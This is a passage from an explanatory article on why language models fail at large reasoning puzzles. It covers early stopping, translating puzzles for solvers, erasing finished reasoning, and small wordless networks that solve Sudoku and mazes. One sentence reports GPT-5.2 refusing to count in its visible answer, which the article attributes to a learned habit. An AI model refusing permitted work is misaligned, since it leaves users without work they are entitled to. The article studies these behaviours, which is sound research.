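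At the highest setting, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed without returning an answer. They all failed after one to four hours, most after two to three. Waugh attributes this to a time limit on the server. If the model had been able to finish, it could have scored anywhere from 27% to 62%. The puzzles that timed out were probably harder than average, so its score would likely have been well below 62%.

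Waugh's results also show that solution length is a poor measure of the reasoning required. The number of required moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, while how far a standard program could compress the list of moves explained about 39%. Long solutions full of repeated patterns may be easier than short ones in which every move needs a separate decision.

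### Habit, surrender or budget

A model might write less on a larger problem for several reasons. Its training may have favored traces of a certain length and included few longer ones. It may in effect classify the problem as too hard and stop early. A limit on tokens or time may also restrict how much it writes.

A token limit can't explain the drop in the grammar test, where the models stopped at about a tenth of what they were allowed. *LongReasonArena* also found almost no change from giving Qwen3-8B a longer context window. Unlike a token limit, the reasoning-effort setting changes how much the model tries to write. Its effects on Tents and Waugh's puzzles show that models at low settings fail partly because they write too little.

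Giving up can be sensible when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a model that carefully applied a large set of rules would reach a reliable answer 5% of the time and have to guess otherwise. It would be right 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, a small improvement for tens of thousands of tokens. This could explain why models switch to guessing in the grammar test. It explains Tents less well, since a random arrangement of tents is almost never right, although a model that predicts it will fail can still save tokens by stopping.

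The same behaviour could be a habit learned in training. A model that never solves the largest puzzles during reinforcement learning gets no reward for long attempts at them. If the training also penalises long answers, a short failure scores better than a long one. Only o3-mini wrote less on large Tents grids, which suggests that something in its training was responsible. GPT-5.2's refusal to count in its visible answer also looks like a habit, because it could evidently do the task with internal reasoning on.

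The explanations overlap, since a model may have learned when to give up, but they predict different effects of certain changes on trace length.

| Change | Learned habit | Giving up | Token or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limits | Little change | Little change | Longer traces |
| Make a large problem easier but keep its text as long | Little change | The model persists for longer | Little change |
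| Train on long, successful traces from other tasks | Longer traces | Little change | Little change |

The plain chains used by Rameshkumar and colleagues would suit the second test, because putting the links in path order made the problem far easier without changing its length. Researchers could compare how many tokens a model uses on the ordered and shuffled versions before it stops or begins to guess.

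Making a model continue when it stops too early may not help. Encouraging longer reasoning barely raised accuracy on the deeper swapping puzzles of Guo and colleagues. A more direct test would have the model continue traces that ended early and compare the results with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. If the continued traces reached the right answer more often, stopping early would have been a cause of the failures. If they did no better, the model had probably already lost information that more steps could not recover.

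## Solving the same problems with code, stored state or no words

If large problems are hard because a model has to write out the steps, it should do better when something else does some of the writing. A conventional program can do the searching, or software can delete finished reasoning from the text. Some networks solve puzzles without producing any words.

### Translating a puzzle for a solver

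A model that can run code only has to translate the puzzle's rules, because a program does the search, including the iteration and backtracking. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4o on the 1,000 logic grids of *ZebraLogic*. Their prompt included a worked example in which every clue became one line of code. For instance, the clue that the people who like red and yellow live next to each other became a rule that their house numbers differ by one. A solver then looked for an arrangement that satisfied every line.

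GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the grids by reasoning in words and 71.7% by writing Python in this style. Without the example, it solved only 38.1% with Python, because it tended to do part of the reasoning itself and write programs that skipped steps. The table gives the percentage solved for some of the 25 grid sizes, each with 40 puzzles.

| Houses × attributes | Possible fillings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in words | GPT-4o with Python | GPT-4o with Prolog |
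|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10.0 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| 4 × 5 | 8 million | 2.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| 4 × 6 | 191 million | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 billion | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

Accuracy can also collapse when a model writes programs. GPT-4o scored at least 65% with Prolog at every size with up to 8 million possible fillings, and 0% at every size with more than 190 million. The Prolog programs most likely tried the fillings one after another and ran out of time. Mistranslated clues would be unlikely to produce such a sharp boundary, and GPT-4o still solved over 60% of some of the same grids in Python.

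The Python scores fell more gradually. One mistranslated clue can spoil a puzzle, and larger grids have more clues, so the pⁿ formula still applies, but n is the number of clues instead of search steps. On the five sizes with more than ten billion fillings, GPT-4o with Python averaged 23.5%. In *ZebraLogic*, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 both scored higher in the same range without code. So on the largest grids, training a model to reason in words had helped more than giving an ordinary model a solver.

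Translation fails most often when the rules are not stated outright. EntailmentBank is a set of questions in which the model combines everyday scientific facts, step by step, into a conclusion. GPT-4o got 81.8% right in words and 27.4% with Prolog. One fact is that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls when plants absorb it. A program needs a separate rule for each unstated assumption that a person would fill in without effort. The gap is probably exaggerated, because He and Wang gave GPT-4o no worked example for this test, and an example had nearly doubled its score on the grids.

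An older experiment suggests a way to keep the translation from growing with the puzzle. *PuzzleBench* (Mittal, Kartik and colleagues, 2024), later renamed FCoReBench, is a test covering 31 types of problem, such as Sudoku, graph colouring and packing a knapsack. Most of the test puzzles were larger than the solved examples that came with them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 30.5% when it answered directly, compared with 17.9% for random guessing. Translating each puzzle separately for a solver raised the score to only 37.3%.

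GPT-4-Turbo did much better, at 60.5%, when it wrote a program for each type of problem that could translate puzzles of any size and pass them to the solver. Such a program is the same length for a 16 × 16 Sudoku as for a 9 × 9 one. Mittal and colleagues then ran each program on the small solved examples and told the model what had gone wrong. With up to four rounds of corrections and the best of five programs for each type, the score rose to 93.6%. The solver helps only if the model can describe the problem correctly. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, scored 10.8% with the solver before any corrections, which is worse than guessing.

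Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, repeated Apple's four puzzles with a Python interpreter and other aids. Given the same tools, reasoning models outperformed ordinary models at every level of difficulty, and they made large gains on River Crossing and Blocks World. Both kinds of model still failed on some puzzles. But Song and colleagues kept Apple's original boat sizes, so any crossing with six or more pairs was still impossible.

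They attribute the original failures largely to answers too long to print, and give Blocks World with 13 blocks as an example. But the number of moves in that puzzle grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, so the answer for 13 blocks is short. If a program helps there, it must do so by finding or carrying out the moves more reliably. In the test by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini failed the five-pair crossing in text but solved it with code, which supports the same conclusion.

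### Erasing finished work

Code removes both the search and the record-keeping from the text. *PENCIL*, the method of Yang and colleagues, leaves the search to the model and cleans up the record. The model learns to write three markers. One opens a subtask, one separates the working from the result, and one closes the subtask. As soon as the closing marker appears, the software applies a fixed rule:

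context + working + result → context + result.

In the earlier search for numbers that add up to 15, the model had to go back from a total of 14 to a total of 9 after trying the 5. With this method, the text would contain "9 chosen, total 9", then an opening marker and everything the model tried with the 5. Once the model wrote the result "5 fails" and closed the subtask, the software would delete the attempts. The text would then read "9 chosen, total 9; 5 fails", which records the failed option without the outdated total of 14.

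Subtasks can contain further subtasks, so the text only has to hold the branch the model is exploring and the results of finished branches. A program's call stack works the same way.

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers with 10.6 million parameters on two kinds of logic problem. One was 3-SAT, where the models only had to decide whether a solution exists. The other adds variables for which the conditions must hold whatever values those variables take. The comparison models learned from the same traces with the same markers, but the software erased nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 100 test problems of each size.

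| Variables | 3-SAT, nothing erased | 3-SAT, erased | Second kind, nothing erased | Second kind, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 100 |
| 7 | 84 | 99 | 74 | 100 |
| 8 | 63 | 100 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 73 | 100 |

Guessing would score 50% on 3-SAT. A model with 25 million parameters showed the same contrast on logic grids. On 3 × 3 grids, the versions with and without erasing both answered 99% of the questions correctly. On 5 × 5 grids, the model scored 97% with erasing and 25% without. However, it only had to name the owner of the fish, so guessing would score 20% at that size. Its steps matched the reference solution only 78% of the time, and it would probably have scored lower on *ZebraLogic*, which requires every cell to be right.

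Performance declined without erasing because the models ran out of room. All these models had a context window of 2,048 tokens. At ten variables, the longest trace for the second kind of problem ran to 151,661 tokens, about 74 times the window's size, and Yang and colleagues cut off whatever didn't fit. With erasing, the longest text was 649 tokens. These results are weaker evidence about a model with a million-token window that has room for its old attempts but gets confused by them.

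Even with no limit on the window, the version with erasing learned with less computation on problems with three to six variables. Some of that saving comes from its shorter text, which takes less computation per token. On 3 × 3 grids, the ordinary version could match the version with erasing if it had a larger model and a longer window.

With erasing, the model still writes as many tokens as before but erases most of them along the way. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer with this kind of erasing can simulate any computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory by writing about T tokens, while keeping at most about S in view at any time. An ordinary chain of thought would need to keep about T in view.

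The proof depends on when the model summarises. It waits until the text is twice as long as the state it needs to keep, which takes S tokens. By then it has written about S new tokens, and the summary adds about S more, so summarising roughly doubles the total number of tokens written. Rewriting the state after every step would add S tokens to each step.

### Restarting from a note

Song and colleagues applied a looser version of this idea to existing models. Their scratchpad lets a model write part of the answer and a note on the current state. The next call contains the puzzle, the instructions and the note, but none of the earlier reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi with 1,023 moves could take three calls of 300, 300 and 423 moves.

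The note is also the weak point, because if it puts a disk on the wrong peg, every later call starts from an illegal or useless position, with nothing in its context that could expose the mistake. The million-move solution by Meyerson and colleagues also restarted from a written position, but it took a vote on every move. *PENCIL* has the same risk because it deletes the working that led to each result. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines its erasing rule with a separate memory that the model can consult, so information deleted from the context need not be lost.

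Software can also store the state. In part of *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, a program kept track of the board while models made moves, and models could ask it whether they had broken any rules. Waugh found gains of 4.8 to 30 percentage points over answering in one reply, with the largest gains for models that had reasoned little or not at all before answering. Most models tried only 30 puzzles this way, so a gain of 30 points is about nine puzzles. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the gain of 4.8 points was four puzzles out of 84. Because models could also check for errors, the test can't separate the benefit of stored state from the benefit of feedback.

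Accurate records don't guarantee correct inferences either. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) gave models a table of the remaining possibilities in Clue, a board game in which players deduce which cards are hidden. The models' accusations became more accurate, but GPT-4o-mini made wrong deductions at about the same rate as without the table.

### A network that crosses out candidates

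A much more drastic replacement gets rid of the text. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* describes a network with about 800,000 parameters, a tiny number next to any current language model, that solves Sudoku without writing anything. For each of the 81 cells, it stores which of the nine digits are still possible, which makes 729 yes-or-no entries. The network then repeats four operations:

1. It passes the entries through its four layers 16 times and estimates how likely each remaining candidate is.
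2. It crosses out every candidate with a probability below about 10%.
3. It checks for a contradiction, such as a cell with no candidates left. If it finds one, this attempt starts again from the original puzzle.
4. If the grid is neither solved nor contradictory, it picks a random unsolved cell, enters the most likely digit and continues.

The software runs 64 such attempts at once. After the network crosses out a correct digit, it can't restore that digit within the same attempt, so the training penalises this mistake eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong candidate.

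The network trained for 13 minutes on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. It solved 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles within 1,000 rounds. Three versions of the network together gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, and in all their other failures they gave no answer.

This success still depended on iteration and backtracking. When the researchers cut the 16 passes to four in a network they had already trained, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 90.3%, and with a single pass it fell to 3.8%. Search was also necessary, since about 75% of the puzzles were still unsolved after one round.

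The form of the stored state also mattered. Normally, only the table of candidates passes from one round to the next. When the researchers also passed on the network's internal numbers, which could in principle hold much richer information, accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 71.6%. A version with a separate internal scratchpad reached only 43.3%, though it was also handicapped by a design change that lowered accuracy even when it passed nothing on. Still, the comparison suggests that the network benefits more from an exact, explicit record than from the absence of words.

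### The same puzzles given to frontier models

In October 2026, the researchers tested three current language models on the first 50 test puzzles of three kinds: Sudoku-Extreme, mazes of 30 × 30 cells and Snowflake Sudoku. A Snowflake puzzle consists of joined hexagons, each divided into six cells. The digits 1 to 6 must all appear in every hexagon and around every point where three hexagons meet. The table gives the percentage solved, with the average number of output tokens per puzzle in brackets.

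| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 (50,794) | 100 (3,797) | 26 (14,319) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 (28,336) | 100 (2,303) | 26 (11,906) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 (18,797) | 96 (2,447) | 12 (11,457) |

The models ran at high reasoning effort, with limits of 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. On Sudoku-Extreme, many of the failures were attempts that returned no answer. Claude reached the token limit on 14 puzzles, and service errors ended Astra's attempts on 6 and Sol's on 11, some of them after most of an hour. Of the answers returned, about 75% of Claude's, 77% of Astra's and 56% of Sol's were correct. Much of the gap between Claude's and Astra's scores therefore came from Claude running out of tokens.

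Most of the wrong Sudoku answers repeated a digit in a row, column or box. Repeats are easy to check for in a finished grid, so these models either didn't check or had no room left to fix any they found.

The prompts help explain the extreme scores on the other two puzzles. The Snowflake prompt numbered every cell and listed every group of cells that had to differ, so the model never had to work out which cells belonged together. The Snowflake puzzles also needed much less search: a simple solver made a median of three guesses. The maze prompt identified cells only by their position. The model received 30 rows of 30 characters, with a blank space for each open cell, and had to return the whole maze with the route marked.

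Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed mazes, nearly always because one row had 29 characters. This looks like the trouble models have counting identical letters, and has little to do with finding a route. But excluding the malformed mazes would raise the best score only from 26% to about 40%. In another 14 to 21 mazes per model, the route reached the goal but wasn't the shortest.

A 1.8-million-parameter version of the small network solved 99.8% of the mazes. Most of its few errors were also routes slightly longer than the shortest, so neither kind of model was reliably comparing all possible routes. The 99.8% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the test mazes to choose which stage of training to report.

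These comparisons don't fairly test reasoning in words against reasoning without them. The small network was trained on puzzles of the same kind, can do nothing else, and had 64 parallel attempts, with software to restart them. The language models had one attempt each and no training for these particular tests. When the researchers adapted the network to ARC, where the solver has to discover a new rule for every puzzle, its score levelled off at about 36% and searching did not improve it.

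Training on the task isn't enough alone, though. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model about a thousand times larger than their network, to give the solutions to 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without written reasoning. It solved none of 256 test puzzles. On easier Sudokus made by blanking random cells of a finished grid, separately trained copies were right 98.6% of the time with one empty cell, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. The small network, trained on 1,000 hard puzzles without extra variants, solved 96.5% of the hard test puzzles. The small network could repeat its computation and search, while the language model had to get every cell right with no chance to revise.

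In an earlier round of tests, in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored zero on all three kinds of puzzle, with 200 puzzles of each. Three strong models failing every Snowflake puzzle points to a problem with the test, especially since some of the puzzles contained more clues than necessary, which should have made them easier. The April Snowflake puzzles also came from a different generator. For both reasons, the scores don't show that language models went from zero to near-perfect on Snowflake in six months.

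### Where wordless models slow down

Every Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has 81 cells, so the puzzles differ in how much search they need but not in size. Snowflake puzzles do vary in size. The researchers trained the wordless network on Snowflake puzzles with four to six hexagons, and it also got worse when they tested it on larger ones.

| Hexagons | Cells | Solved | Wrong answer | Solved by a similar network without search |
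|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 48 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 51.8% |
| 9 | 54 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 3.3% |

Search made the decline much less steep but couldn't eliminate it, because by ten hexagons the network often accepted grids that broke the rules. When it was trained on puzzles with six to eight hexagons, it solved 98.9% of puzzles with ten. A model's score can therefore fall on larger puzzles because of what it was trained on, even when it doesn't reason in text.

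The network tended to repeat failed choices, which lowered its accuracy from 99.9% when it started again to 79.5% when it went back only one decision. Accuracy recovered to 99.0% when the software ruled out the failed digit. This repetition resembles the loops in written traces, but here it can't come from copying earlier words.

Latent reasoning models, which write no words between steps, also backtrack. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examined a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal numbers through the same four layers up to 30 times. The researchers recorded its leading answer to a multiple-choice question after every pass. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final answer.

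In 72% of these reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The model ended at the right answer in 52% of the reversals. This is a limited form of backtracking, because the model only has to shift its preference among four given options and never has to rebuild an earlier position.

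Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied small looped networks that solve Sudokus, mazes, Countdown and ARC puzzles. Such a network starts from arbitrary internal numbers and runs them repeatedly through the same layers until its answer stops changing. For the same puzzle and network, they changed only the starting numbers and counted the loops until the answer settled.

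On easy puzzles, similar starting numbers led to similar settling times, but on hard ones a tiny change in those numbers could make the settling time many times longer. A map of the settling times for hard puzzles was a fractal, with fine detail that continued as the researchers zoomed in.

To find out what caused the delays, Lai and colleagues translated the internal numbers into answers partway through. The slow runs had spent a long time near almost-correct solutions. In Sudoku these were grids with a few repeated digits, and in mazes, routes into dead ends. Each acted like a mountain pass for a rolling ball, which slows near the top and may roll down either side. Two runs that began almost identically could leave on different sides and take very different paths to the same answer.

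The researchers then watched this behaviour develop in a small network learning to solve eight equations with eight unknowns. Early in training, the network settled on a nearby wrong answer and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, it became able to leave wrong answers and its accuracy rose abruptly, but it still lingered near them on the way to the right one. The unstable behaviour appeared only in the unknowns that took several steps to work out, not in those the network could find by direct substitution.

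None of these networks writes anything down, so at least part of the difficulty must come from search itself. But Lai and colleagues claim more than their experiments show when they call such slowdowns inevitable in modern reasoning models. They left out cases where fewer than 90% of the starting points led to the network's final solution, so their results describe delays more than failures. They also report that more intricate maps go with longer average times, but both measures come from the same loop counts, and longer times leave more room for variation. They tested no model that reasons in words, so their results don't show how much of a language model's trouble with a hard Sudoku has the same cause.
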